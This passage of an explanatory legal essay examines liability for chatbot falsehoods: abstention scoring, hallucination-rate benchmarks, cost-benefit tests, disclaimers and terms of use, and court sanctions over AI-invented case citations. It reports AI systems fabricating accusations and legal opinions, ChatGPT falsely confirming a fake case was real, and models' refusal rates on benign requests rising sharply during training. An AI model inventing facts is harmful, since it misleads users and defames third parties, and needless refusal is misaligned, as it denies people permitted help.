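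If the threshold is 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25, or three points. (The paper gives it as two, but its formula produces three.) At 60% confidence, the expected score for answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. At 80% confidence, it is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2, so the model should answer. Under plain accuracy scoring, the expected scores would be 0.6 and 0.8, compared with zero for abstaining, so guessing would score better than abstaining in both cases, and even at 1% confidence.

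A developer could set different thresholds for different subjects. A threshold of 0.9 carries a penalty of nine points. A threshold of 0.99, which carries a penalty of 99 points, might suit a statement that a named person committed a crime. Kalai and colleagues thought it impractical to match the penalties in general tests to real-world harm, because the harm depends on the product and its users. A court has an easier task because it considers one product and one kind of harm.

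The rule works only if a model's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. A model that is 95% confident in an invented conviction will still state it at most thresholds. There is some reason to think confidence can be a good guide, because the paper cites earlier research in which models' internal activity carried information about whether their answers were right. The paper also suggests an audit, in which a tester asks the same questions at several thresholds and checks whether the model makes fewer errors as the threshold rises. It leaves open whether existing models would pass. The paper does not include a model trained with the new scoring, so a claimant who relied on the rule would still need an expert to show that it works in practice.

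### How often leading models guess

Current AI models differ widely in tests by Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that compares them. The firm's AA-Omniscience test gives each model 3,000 questions on subjects including law, health and business. The models answer in their own words, without web search or other tools, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

Artificial Analysis reports a "hallucination rate" for each model. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. In late October, its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, an earlier Google model.

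Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the rate as the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and questions the model did not attempt. A rate of 59% therefore means that 59% of the responses that were not correct were wrong answers, not that 59% of all the model's answers were false.

The share of all questions that a model gets wrong is much lower. Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 11% of the remaining 42%, which is just under 5% of all questions. The firm's figures imply that Opus 5.5 answered about 65% of the questions correctly and about 17% incorrectly. Carbon therefore gave about seven fewer right answers per 100 questions than Opus, and about 13 fewer wrong ones.

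This is good evidence that a developer can build a capable model that usually abstains when it does not know the answer. Carbon came first in the firm's overall ranking in October and answered more questions correctly than Argon.

However, a low rate does not by itself make a design better. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would have a rate of zero and be useless. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) shows the trade-off on an older version of the test. Argon's rate was 15%, against 51% for GPT-6 Astra, but Argon answered only 50% of the questions correctly, against 63%. Their overall scores were close, at 42 and 43, because that score subtracts wrong answers from right ones. If it subtracted three points for each wrong answer, as it would with a threshold of 0.75, Argon would score about 28 and Astra about 6. The better design therefore depends on how much harm a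 wrong answer does.

OpenAI could also object that Google's models differ from its own in many ways, and that it could not have made its models as cautious without losing something else. A comparison between two versions of one developer's model would be harder to dismiss, but it can also mislead. GPT-6 Astra's rate on the current test was 50% in October, and its successor's was 59%. This does not prove that the newer model gives more false answers, because if it can answer more questions correctly, its rate is based on fewer and probably harder ones.

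Courts also generally judge a design by what was feasible when the company released it. Carbon was available only to selected users in October 2026, so its results don't show what OpenAI could have built in May 2023. The test excludes web search, which most chatbots now have, and has no questions about private people. The gap between the models is better evidence about guessing in general than about any particular false accusation.

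### Testing for invented lawsuits

A Swiss project has run a test much closer to Walters's case. Apertus is a family of open models from ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes how the project's safety team tested, before releasing version 1.5, whether the models would defame private people. The testers imagined a user who looks up a real person and receives partly wrong, damaging information.

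One test used a two-stage prompt to check whether a model would treat a nonexistent lawsuit as real. Another checked whether it would produce a biography that identified a private person correctly but gave false details about their life. The tests were run in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian. Serbian was included because it has less training text and a different alphabet.

The models almost always rejected the invented lawsuit, except in Serbian. Most also refused to write about the private people. The rest added disclaimers or gave too little detail for a reader to connect the text with a real person. Results varied a lot between languages and names. The team thought the models did better than other common open models and decided that the remaining problems did not justify delaying the release.

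Xu and colleagues give no figures for these tests, so nobody can calculate an error rate from them or check the comparison with other models. A model that refuses many requests of all kinds would also do well on them. The report still helps a claimant because it shows that a publicly funded team, with far less money than OpenAI or Google, thought of this harm and tested for it before release. A larger company would struggle to argue that such a test was too difficult or expensive.

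A claimant's expert could turn the same idea into stronger evidence by asking the defendant's model several thousand questions about real people, with and without the proposed precaution, and counting the false accusations. The expert would also need to count the accurate answers that the precaution blocked, because the developer will. Some questions should be in languages other than English, given what happened in Serbian.

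### Weighing the cost of a precaution

A precaution that works may still be too burdensome to require. American courts often use a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor with no attendant on board. Under this test, a person should take a precaution if its burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss. If the precaution would only reduce the risk, the relevant probability is the amount by which it would do so. Courts weigh the risks and benefits of an alternative design in much the same way.

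The following numbers are invented to show how the test works. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 million answers a year about named people, and 1,000 of them contain a false accusation. A filter that checks accusations against sources, and makes the model abstain if it finds none, would cut the number of false accusations to 100. The average loss from a false accusation is $20,000. The filter costs $5 million a year to run. It also blocks some true and useful answers, which costs users another $5 million.

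The filter's total burden is $10 million, or 10 cents per answer. It prevents 900 accusations that would have caused $18 million in losses, or 18 cents per answer, so the developer should install it.

The result is sensitive to the assumptions. In each of the lower rows of this table, one number changes and the filter is no longer worth its cost.

| Assumption | Loss prevented | Burden | Should the developer install the filter? |
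|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | $18 million | $10 million | Yes |
| Average loss is $10,000 | $9 million | $10 million | No |
| Filter prevents only 400 accusations | $8 million | $10 million | No |
| Blocked answers cost users $15 million | $18 million | $20 million | No |

The developer usually has the best information about how many accusations its system produces and how many the filter would stop. The average loss is harder to estimate, because most false answers probably reach one person who does nothing about them, while a few lead to someone losing a job or a contract. A court would rarely have figures this neat, and a jury may simply ask whether the precaution seems worth the trouble. The calculation still shows which facts the two sides should argue about, though it leaves out whether someone else, such as the user, could have checked the answer more easily.

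The test also limits who can recover damages for negligence. If the developer installs the filter, 100 people a year will still face a false accusation, and they will probably have no negligence claim because the developer took reasonable care.

### When caution blocks useful answers

A developer's strongest objection is that a model can become so cautious that it stops being useful. In the Apertus project, Xu and colleagues tracked how often their models refused a set of requests that mostly look more dangerous than they are. Over the later stages of training, the refusal rate rose from 3.6% to 81.5% for the smaller model and from 2.9% to 67.6% for the larger one. Most of the smaller model's increase came in one stage, in which it learned from pairs of better and worse answers. Xu and colleagues warn that some of the requests deserved a refusal, so only the trend is meaningful.

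If a court had ordered the Apertus team to prevent false accusations above all else, the order might have encouraged them to make the model refuse to discuss anyone's criminal record. But someone who asks whether a builder has been convicted of fraud may have a good reason, and a blanket refusal protects dishonest builders along with honest ones.

But these figures concern requests that sound harmful, whereas abstention concerns facts that the model does not know. A model can say that it found no record of a lawsuit against Mark Walters and still summarise a lawsuit that exists. Google's two models suggest that some progress is possible without such large losses. Carbon answered ten percentage points more questions correctly than Argon, while its hallucination rate rose by seven points but stayed well below those of its main competitors. The Hand test also already includes the useful answers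 lost to refusals as part of the burden. A developer that relies on this loss should show how many useful answers its users would lose, and a claimant should propose a precaution narrow enough to keep that number low.

### Errors that no model avoids

Developers can also cite research to argue that some falsehoods are inevitable. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) showed that a model that predicts text well should produce some false statements even under ideal conditions. OpenAI's expert made a more practical version of this argument in Walters's case.

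The 2023 paper supports a narrower conclusion than its title suggests. Its result applies to models whose probabilities closely match the text they learned from, and the paper notes that later training reduces hallucinations but makes that match less close. The 2025 paper adds that a model could avoid all errors by always answering "I don't know". Such a model would be useless, but it shows that false answers are not mathematically inevitable for every system. The mathematics does rule out a model that both reproduces the patterns of its training text and never errs.

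Negligence law does not require perfection. Surgeons cannot prevent every infection, but they still have to wash their hands. Rates of 4% and 59% on the same test suggest that much guessing is avoidable, even if some is not.

Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* that fabrication is a foreseeable engineering risk. They modelled the drafting of a brief like the one in *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case in which lawyers filed six judicial opinions that ChatGPT had invented. In their simulation, a question with little real authority gradually pushes the system towards fabrication. It produces six passages of sound legal reasoning and then a fictitious case.

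This is limited as proof. The simulation reduces a language model to a single component, and the researchers chose the numbers that represent true and false content. It shows that such a sudden switch can happen in a very simple system, but not how often it happens in ChatGPT. A developer may also foresee a risk without being able to prevent it. The paper says that liability for the companies that supply the software "may become a viable theory", but that the lawyer who signs a brief is responsible for its contents under existing rules. The paper's account would help a claimant more if experiments on real models confirmed it, because a developer could then make its system more cautious on questions with little authority.

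### Industry practice

A developer can say that it trained and tested its model as everyone else did. The judge in *Walters* gave weight to OpenAI's "industry-leading efforts", and the survey of ten tests in the 2025 paper suggests that rewarding guesses was the industry's custom. Kalai and colleagues add that tests designed to measure hallucination had not been widely adopted. One company could not change the custom alone, and a company whose model abstained more would have fallen in the rankings that customers use.

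American courts treat custom as evidence of reasonable care, but not as conclusive evidence. Hand also wrote the best-known opinion on this, in a 1932 case about two tugboats that lost their barges in a storm. The tugs had missed weather warnings because they had no working radios. Most tug owners did not supply radios at the time, but Hand held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an available precaution. By the same reasoning, tests that reward guessing would be a poor excuse for a developer whose model guesses. Fear of a lower ranking is a commercial reason for guessing rather than a safety reason, and the developer can penalize wrong answers in training whatever other people's tests reward.

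Industry custom may also be changing. Artificial Analysis now separately scores how well a model avoids guessing when it doesn't know the answer. This score makes up only 5% of its overall ranking, compared with 10% for accuracy on the same questions. But as more developers report low rates of guessing, a company that still rewards it will find it harder to argue that its practice is normal.

### Proof in a single case

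Because the evidence so far concerns averages, a developer can admit that a precaution would have prevented many false accusations but deny that it would have prevented the one in the lawsuit. Like Walters, the claimant may also be unable to reproduce the accusation.

Statistics can sometimes show that a precaution would probably have prevented a false output. If a filter would have stopped 900 of 1,000 false accusations, and nothing distinguishes the one about the claimant from the rest, there is a 90% chance that the filter would have stopped it. The ordinary civil standard requires only more than 50%. A court might still want evidence about the particular output, but the claimant has a reasonable case.

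Under the same arithmetic, every claimant can lose. Suppose the filter would have stopped only 400 of the 1,000 accusations, but the average loss was $50,000. It would have prevented losses of $20 million at a cost of $10 million, so the developer should have installed it. Yet each victim could show only a 40% chance that it would have helped them. Under the ordinary standard of proof, all 1,000 could lose even though the developer was careless towards all of them. Some American courts compensate people for a lost chance, but mostly in medical cases. A regulator that can act on the overall pattern would not face this problem.

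Better records can improve a claimant's chances of proving that a precaution would have prevented the false output. If the developer has kept the version of the model that produced the accusation, an expert can enter the same conversation hundreds of times with and without the precaution and measure how the precaution affects the responses to that request. Claimants should ask the developer early to preserve the model and its logs, because companies often replace their models.

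Some conversations already contain evidence that the false output could have been avoided. In the transcript from Walters's case, ChatGPT first replied that it could not open the link, then made the false accusation a few lines later. An expert could cite that first reply as the safer output rather than having to imagine one.

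## Judging what a disclaimer does

A developer that could have prevented a false output often replies that it warned people about such errors. Lawyers tend to call any reply like this a disclaimer, but the word covers several things with different legal effects.

Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells a homeowner that a local builder has a conviction for fraud. A line under the text box warns that the chatbot can make mistakes, which may make her doubt the answer. When she opened her account, she also accepted a contract term that excludes the developer's liability for her losses, and this may take away her right to compensation even if she never read it. The same contract tells her to check answers before acting on them, so the developer can blame her if she doesn't. She may also know from the news that chatbots make things up, and the developer can cite this public knowledge to argue that nobody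 should have believed the answer.

The builder never saw the warning or agreed to a contract. If the homeowner hires someone else, the developer can use the warning against the builder only by arguing that she didn't believe the accusation or shouldn't have.

### Current terms at four companies

OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* apply to individuals in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, and its *Terms of Use* (2026) apply to individuals elsewhere. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) cover its chatbot Claude, and Microsoft (2025) has separate terms for its consumer chatbot, Copilot. For Google's chatbot Gemini, the clearest wording is on the help page *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps*.

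| Company | Accuracy | Reliance | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, outside Europe | Output may not accurately reflect real people, places or facts | Users must evaluate output before using or sharing it | Users bear the "sole risk"; OpenAI pays at most $100 or 12 months' fees, whichever is more |
| OpenAI, Europe | Same warning | Same instruction | OpenAI promises reasonable skill and care; the cap applies only to business use |
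| Anthropic | Outputs may be materially wrong even if detailed | Users should not rely on outputs without independently confirming them | Users bear the risk; Anthropic pays at most $100 or six months' fees, whichever is more |
| Google | Responses may be inaccurate, including about people | Users should double-check, and not rely on responses as professional advice | Responses "should not be attributed to Google" |
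| Microsoft | Responses can seem convincing and be wrong | Users should check before acting, and not rely on Copilot for important advice | Users bear the risk, and must cover Microsoft's losses from claims over their use |

Anthropic's warning is the most informative of these because it describes a cue that misleads people. A made-up case number looks more credible than a vague claim. Google's line about attribution probably has less effect than its wording suggests, because courts decide whose statement an output is. The Munich court attributed AI overviews to Google over the company's objections.

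OpenAI also forbids users from basing decisions about a person's job, credit, housing or medical care on output about that person. An employer that rejected an applicant over a conviction ChatGPT had invented would be breaking its contract with OpenAI, but the applicant would still not get the job.

Microsoft's terms include the sentence "Copilot is for entertainment purposes only." ITPro reported that the company had used similar wording since 2023 and, after users posted the line on social media, planned to change it.

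Programmers accept similar terms when they use AI coding tools. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compared 14 policy documents for nine such tools, some of which can carry out long tasks alone. Two researchers independently classified what each document said about who owned the output and who was responsible for mistakes. The companies generally gave users whatever rights they had in the generated code and made users responsible for checking that it was correct and lawful.

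The companies differed more over who pays when someone else sues. Replit, Cursor and JetBrains required users to cover certain company losses. OpenAI protected business customers against some claims over outputs, but not customers who had switched off or ignored relevant safety features. Treude found that companies rarely showed these obligations in the product itself, so a programmer might see them only when opening an account. The study compares wording and does not test whether a court would enforce it.

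### Whether a warning makes an accusation unbelievable

A false statement is defamatory only if a reasonable reader could take it as fact. The Georgia judge in Walters's case relied on OpenAI's warnings, along with Riehl's experience and the chatbot's contradictory replies. The Delaware judge in Starbuck's case postponed considering Google's disclaimers.

A general warning should have only a limited effect on belief, even for someone who takes it seriously. If the homeowner thinks the chatbot is right about criminal records 90% of the time, she already knows it is sometimes wrong, but she should still conclude that the builder is probably a fraudster. With three other builders available, even a 20% chance of fraud may be enough for her to hire one of them instead. The builder can therefore lose the job even if the homeowner read the warning, understood it and doubted the answer.

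A newspaper could not protect itself by printing at the foot of every page that some of its articles might be false. Developers can reply that a newspaper employs people to check its articles, while readers know that a chatbot has no editor. That reply is fair for a chatbot that people use mainly to write fiction or first drafts, but less convincing for a product that people use to look up facts. The Munich court rejected a similar argument from Google.

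A warning about the particular answer would do more than a general disclaimer. If the chatbot had added that it found no court record of the conviction, a reasonable reader would have had much less reason to believe the accusation. But a developer whose system can detect that the record is missing could also stop the system from making the accusation.

### When a warning can replace a safer design

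In negligence, a warning can be part of the care a developer takes. A company usually has to warn people about dangers it should know of and that they would not otherwise notice. In judging a warning, a court considers how prominent it was and whether it described the actual danger. For example, "can make mistakes" poorly describes the danger of a system that will invent the contents of a document it failed to open.

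Courts don't usually require a warning about an obvious danger, such as the sharpness of a kitchen knife. A developer could argue that hallucinations are now so well known that they need no warning either. But knowing that chatbots make mistakes doesn't tell a user which answer is false, in the way that looking at a knife shows which edge is sharp. Public knowledge of hallucinations can also help the claimant, because a developer can hardly call a widely known danger unforeseeable.

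A warning does not normally excuse a hazard that a reasonable design would remove. The American Law Institute, an influential body of judges, lawyers and academics, took this position in its 1998 restatement of product liability law. If a manufacturer can reasonably make a saw with a guard over the blade, it should fit the guard and not just print a warning. People forget warnings or stop noticing them, and the guard protects them even when they do.

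For a chatbot, the equivalent of a safety guard might be declining to answer, or a filter that checks accusations against sources. If such a precaution would have prevented the false output at a reasonable cost, a disclaimer under the text box should not shield the developer from liability. If no reasonable precaution would have prevented it, a clear warning may be the best that anyone could do. The restatement deals with products, so a court that treats the chatbot as a service does not have to follow it. It would still have to ask whether a warning was enough, and the reasons for preferring a guard would be just as strong.

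The instruction to check an answer matters mainly when the user sues. In most American states, a jury can reduce compensation for an injured person who was partly at fault. A user who relied on a chatbot for a drug dose without looking at the packet might therefore receive less. The instruction helps the developer less if the user had no practical way to check, or used the chatbot because checking was too hard or expensive.

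### Experiments on warnings and reliance

Warnings change how people use AI answers but do not reliably help them tell good answers from bad ones. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) tested three ways of discouraging blind trust in a language model, including a disclaimer about relying on it. The study's 400 online participants answered logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated quantities from pictures. They answered first alone, then again after seeing the model's advice.

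The measures reduced over-reliance, which means people accepted wrong advice less often. But the measures generally did not make reliance more appropriate, which suggests that people also rejected good advice more often. In some conditions, participants became more confident after wrongly accepting or rejecting the model's advice. One would expect these results from a warning that casts the same doubt on every answer.

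A warning attached to a particular answer may work better. *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers expressed uncertainty in the first person, participants agreed with them less often and got more questions right, seemingly because they accepted fewer wrong answers, although they still accepted some. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

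In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) asked people to choose between cars with the help of a language model. People relied too much on the model when its information was wrong. They were substantially better at spotting the errors when colour-coded highlighting showed the model's confidence in particular facts.

None of these experiments tested accusations about real people, and paid participants in a short study may read warnings more carefully than someone who has seen the same line every day for a year. The studies also used different tasks, so they don't show how much better a specific warning is than a general one. They do weaken two common arguments, one by claimants that warnings never affect anyone and one by developers that a user who saw a warning could identify the false answer.

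Chatbots have become much less likely to include medical warnings in their answers. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tested successive generations of models on 500 medical questions and 1,500 medical images, and searched the replies for disclaimers, such as a statement that the model was not a doctor. The share of language models' answers that included a disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to just under 1% in 2025. For models that interpret images, it fell from 19.6% in 2023 to about 1% in 2025.

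The study counted warnings in the models' replies, so the companies may still have shown a standing notice elsewhere on the screen. Developers can also argue that newer models are more accurate and that users soon ignore a warning that appears on every answer. But earlier models included warnings in their medical answers, which shows that this was feasible. A patient harmed by a confident false answer could ask why the developer stopped including them, particularly if its lawyers now rely on a sentence in the terms of use.

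### What a contract term can take away

A contract term can limit a user's claim even if it didn't affect what the user believed. Under OpenAI's cap outside Europe, a user who pays $20 a month and loses $50,000 because of a false answer could recover at most $240, the price of 12 months' service. Anthropic's cap counts only six months, which would limit recovery to $120. A person who used either service for free could recover up to $100.

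Both companies add that the limits apply only as far as the law permits. OpenAI has chosen California law for its terms outside Europe, and section 1668 of the state's Civil Code invalidates terms that excuse a party from its own fraud or wilful injury. Courts can also refuse to enforce grossly one-sided terms. They are most likely to enforce the cap when an ordinary careless mistake costs the user money.

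Courts may get few chances to decide what a disclaimer does, because OpenAI requires most users outside Europe to take disputes to a private arbitrator. Users can opt out within 30 days of creating an account and can bring small claims in court. Microsoft also has an arbitration clause for users in the United States.

European consumers have much stronger protection against such terms. Under the EU's Unfair Contract Terms Directive, a standard term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance between the parties to the consumer's detriment. The directive's examples of terms that may be unfair include those that exclude liability for a consumer's death or injury, or limit a consumer's rights when a service performs inadequately.

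*Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to the terms of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, DeepSeek and Mistral's Le Chat. Four annotators, working in pairs, read 21 documents from November 2025 and answered a fixed set of questions about each service. No company assured its users, even paying ones, that answers would be accurate. Every company made users responsible for outputs, but none explained how users could control them.

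Pandit and colleagues argue that this combination is potentially unfair, because the company controls the model and the user can only reword the prompt. The argument is strongest when a company makes the user responsible for harm to other people, and weaker when the company only states that answers may be wrong. The directive does not let courts review the fairness of a clearly written term that defines the main subject of the contract, and a developer could argue that it is selling a service that produces fallible answers. A court would have to decide whether the statement describes the service or removes a remedy for its failures.

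The study's general picture also fits some terms better than others. OpenAI promises European users that it will provide its services with reasonable skill and care. Even if it has acted diligently, it accepts responsibility for loss that was reasonably foreseeable when the user agreed to the terms. The accuracy warning may help the user here, because OpenAI would struggle to argue that it could not foresee loss from a false answer after warning in the same document that its output may not reflect real people or facts. It could still argue that the user agreed to check the output.

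None of these terms can bind an affected third party. A contract limits a person's rights because that person agreed to the limits, and the builder agreed to nothing. The homeowner cannot give up the builder's rights. Microsoft tells users it cannot promise that Copilot's responses won't defame someone, but anyone who is defamed keeps any claim they have against Microsoft.

A contract can, however, affect who finally pays. Microsoft and Anthropic ask individual users to indemnify them (cover their losses from certain claims), while OpenAI asks this only of businesses. If the builder won damages from the developer, the developer could try to recover the money from the homeowner. It is doubtful that a court would make her pay for a false accusation that the developer's own model generated, and in Europe such a term would clearly be open to challenge under the unfairness test.

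### Injuries and the ban on contracting out

In the EU, a company that is strictly liable for a defective product cannot use a contract to limit or exclude its liability to the injured person. Both the 1985 product liability directive and the new one contain this ban. If a court finds that a chatbot was a defective product and injured a user, the user's agreement to bear the "sole risk" has no effect on the claim. The same rule protects people who were injured by the product but never used it.

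The ban applies to contract terms, so a warning can still matter when a court decides whether the product was defective. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and judges consider how the company presented it and what instructions came with it. A program clearly sold for practising medical exams need not be as safe as one sold for treating patients. But according to the new directive's preamble, a warning cannot by itself make an otherwise defective product safe. A company that sells a dose calculator with faulty arithmetic cannot make it safe by telling nurses to check every dose.

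The ban applies only where strict liability does. It does not help a user who lost only money or a builder who lost his reputation, because the directive does not cover those harms.

American law reaches a similar result for physical injury by a different route. Under the American Law Institute's restatement, a seller's disclaimer does not defeat a product liability claim for harm to a person. The claimant still has the harder task of persuading the court that the chatbot was a product and that the false answer came from a defect rather than from information.

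### Advertising and the net impression

Under American consumer-protection law, a disclaimer is judged together with the sales pitch. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, can act against deceptive and unfair practices. *Algorithmic UDAP* (Gillis, Stacy and colleagues, 2025) explains that a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer who interprets it reasonably about something material, meaning something that would matter to the consumer's decision.

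Courts judge an advertisement by its net impression, the message an ordinary reader takes from it as a whole. The FTC relied on this test against FleetCor, a company that sold fuel cards to businesses. FleetCor's advertisements promised savings on each gallon of fuel, and small print at the bottom limited the offer. In 2022, a federal district court in Georgia ruled for the FTC without a trial, holding that the small print did not change the impression the headline claims made.

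The relevant claim is usually what an AI company said about its system's accuracy, not the system's false output. If the company advertises expert answers on its front page and puts "do not rely on this" in its terms of use, *FleetCor* suggests that the terms will not correct the advertisement. The FTC would still need to show that the advertisement made a factual promise. A company that calls its chatbot "amazing" has made no testable promise, and Sam Altman's remark that GPT-5 "feels like" talking to an expert is a borderline case.

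A numerical accuracy claim is much easier to challenge. Pieces Technologies, a Texas company, sold hospitals software that summarised patients' conditions, and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The Texas attorney general alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate and that the company had broken the state's law on deceptive trade practices. He did not have to find a patient injured by a false summary. Pieces denied wrongdoing, but in September 2024 it agreed to a settlement about how it would describe its products' accuracy.

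A practice can also be unfair without being deceptive. The agency then has to show a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. An instruction to check answers is relevant to whether consumers could reasonably avoid the injury. It helps the company much more if people can check an answer by opening a link than if they would have to hire a lawyer.

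Individuals cannot sue under the FTC Act. Every state has a similar law, and Gillis and colleagues note that these laws generally let consumers sue, although some states have heavily restricted that right. The builder would have difficulty suing under these state laws too, because the advertising misled the homeowner, not him.

### Useful and fallible at once

Developers face an obvious objection when they sell a system as dependable and then argue in court that nobody should depend on it. Android Authority contrasted Microsoft's advertising, which shows Copilot helping to plan a business strategy, with the company's disclaimer that Copilot is for "entertainment purposes only." Pandit and colleagues argue more generally that either the services cannot reach a good standard or the companies are using disclaimers to escape duties that consumer law would otherwise impose.

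The developers answer that a product can be both useful and fallible. A weather forecaster who refuses to guarantee sunshine tomorrow is not admitting that the forecast is worthless. Likewise, a chatbot may save its users hours of work every week even though its developer cannot guarantee any single answer. This is a good reply to the two-way choice that Pandit and colleagues offer, because it describes a service of decent average quality whose errors are hard to predict.

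A disclaimer does not excuse every mismatch between a company's advertising and its terms. A forecaster who announces a 70% chance of rain promotes the forecast and admits its limits in the same sentence, so people know how far to trust it. An AI company that puts the benefits in its advertising and the limits in its terms leaves most customers knowing only the benefits. The mismatch is worst when a company advertises the very use that its disclaimer rules out. A company can consistently advertise help with drafting a contract that a lawyer should then review, but it contradicts itself if it advertises legal answers for people who can't afford a lawyer and then tells them to consult one.

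The Microsoft terms limit Copilot to personal use and generally exclude Microsoft 365 Copilot products, so a business that bought one of those may have accepted different terms. A court would have to match the advertisement to the customer's actual product and contract. Many customers probably could not do this themselves, since Microsoft uses the name Copilot for both the personal and the Microsoft 365 products.

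### A checklist for judging a disclaimer

A judge or regulator can assess most disclaimers by asking five questions.

- Who saw it? A warning can affect the beliefs of a reader who saw it, and a contract term can bind a user who accepted it. Neither takes away the rights of the person whom the output describes.
- When did they see it? A notice beside the answer can still influence a decision. A paragraph that the user accepted two years earlier probably won't, although it may be binding as a contract.
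- How specific was it? "No court record found for this claim" gives a reader a reason to doubt one answer, while "AI can make mistakes" casts the same doubt on all of them.
- What did the marketing promise? The disclaimer should count for less if the company advertised the same use that it now calls unreasonable, or if it published an accuracy figure that it cannot support.
- What else could the developer have done? If abstention, a filter or a source check would have prevented the falsehood at a reasonable cost, the warning is not a substitute. If nothing reasonable would have worked, a clear and timely warning is good evidence of care.

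## Dividing responsibility among user, deployer and developer

If a disclaimer doesn't settle who is liable, a court may find that several people could have prevented the harm. The homeowner who believed the chatbot's claim about the builder could have looked for a court record, and the developer could have had its software look for one. The argument that the user is responsible because the system is only a tool is strongest when the user is a lawyer.

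### Lawyers who file invented cases

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over an injury on a flight in August 2019. Avianca replied that he had sued too late. His lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT to look for helpful precedents. It generated six fake opinions, which he put into a brief. A colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the brief without checking them. Schwartz did ask ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it answered yes.

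In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool for assistance, but wrote that existing rules give lawyers a "gatekeeping role". He punished them mainly because, as Restrepo and colleagues explain, they kept vouching for the cases after the court had questioned whether those cases existed.

Castel applied Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Under this rule, whoever signs a court paper certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its claims rest on existing law or a serious argument for changing it. Castel answered the lawyers that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

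The rule applies whichever program wrote the draft. In *Farris*, an April 2026 case, a lawyer had used CoCounsel, a product sold to law firms. According to the legal data company Vaquill (2026), the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit warned that errors remain a risk "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers".

Cases in which judges sanction lawyers for filing false AI-generated citations support developers less than they appear to, because Rule 11 lets a judge discipline the people who file papers, not the software company. The judge does not have to decide whether the product was defective. A lawyer who pays a fine could still sue a company that had promised genuine citations, although the contract would probably limit the claim.

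### The count and size of sanctions

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of decisions about AI-generated falsehoods in court papers. It held about 712 decisions in December 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). A British tracker reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October (Lee, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026).

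Charlotin's database counts decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. Many ended with a warning, and most involved people without a lawyer, although news reports sometimes treat every entry as a case of a lawyer being punished. When Vaquill analysed the database in October 2026, it found 1,492 American entries, including 885 involving self-represented people and 587 involving lawyers. Courts had imposed a professional sanction in 116 of the lawyers' cases.

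The number of new cases has fallen during 2026. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better models and tools. Some of the decline may disappear as he finds older decisions. Invented cases are also the easiest mistakes to notice. Hicks describes tests in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on real decisions that courts had since set aside, or conceded points that the client could have won.

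The median penalty was a modest $3,000 in the 158 American lawyers' cases for which Vaquill found a dollar figure. The largest was $110,204, in a dispute between an Oregon woman, Joanne Couvrette, and her brothers over the family winery. The briefs contained 15 references to nonexistent cases and eight invented quotations, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge hands down $110K penalty against 2 lawyers for AI errors*. The judge found that Couvrette's lead lawyer, Stephen Brigandi, had tried to cover up the errors by quietly refiling the argument without them, and dismissed her $12 million case for good.

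In Couvrette's case, about $94,000 of the total covered the legal fees of the people who had to answer the false briefs, and only about $15,000 was fines. Fines are a poor measure of harm because judges set them partly according to how honestly the lawyer behaved once someone noticed the problem. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 and said it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming.

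More than one person can be the "user" of an AI tool. In the winery case, the defendants said that Couvrette herself had probably used AI to draft the briefs, and her lawyers offered no evidence against this. The judge held her partly responsible. He also ordered the local lawyer, Tim Murphy, to pay $14,000 in fees, although Murphy said he had not written, reviewed or signed the briefs. A Delaware judge was more lenient in a 2026 case. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that she found three lawyers in breach of their professional rules but did not fine the local one, who had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility for it anyway.

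### Why the rule suits lawyers better than laypeople

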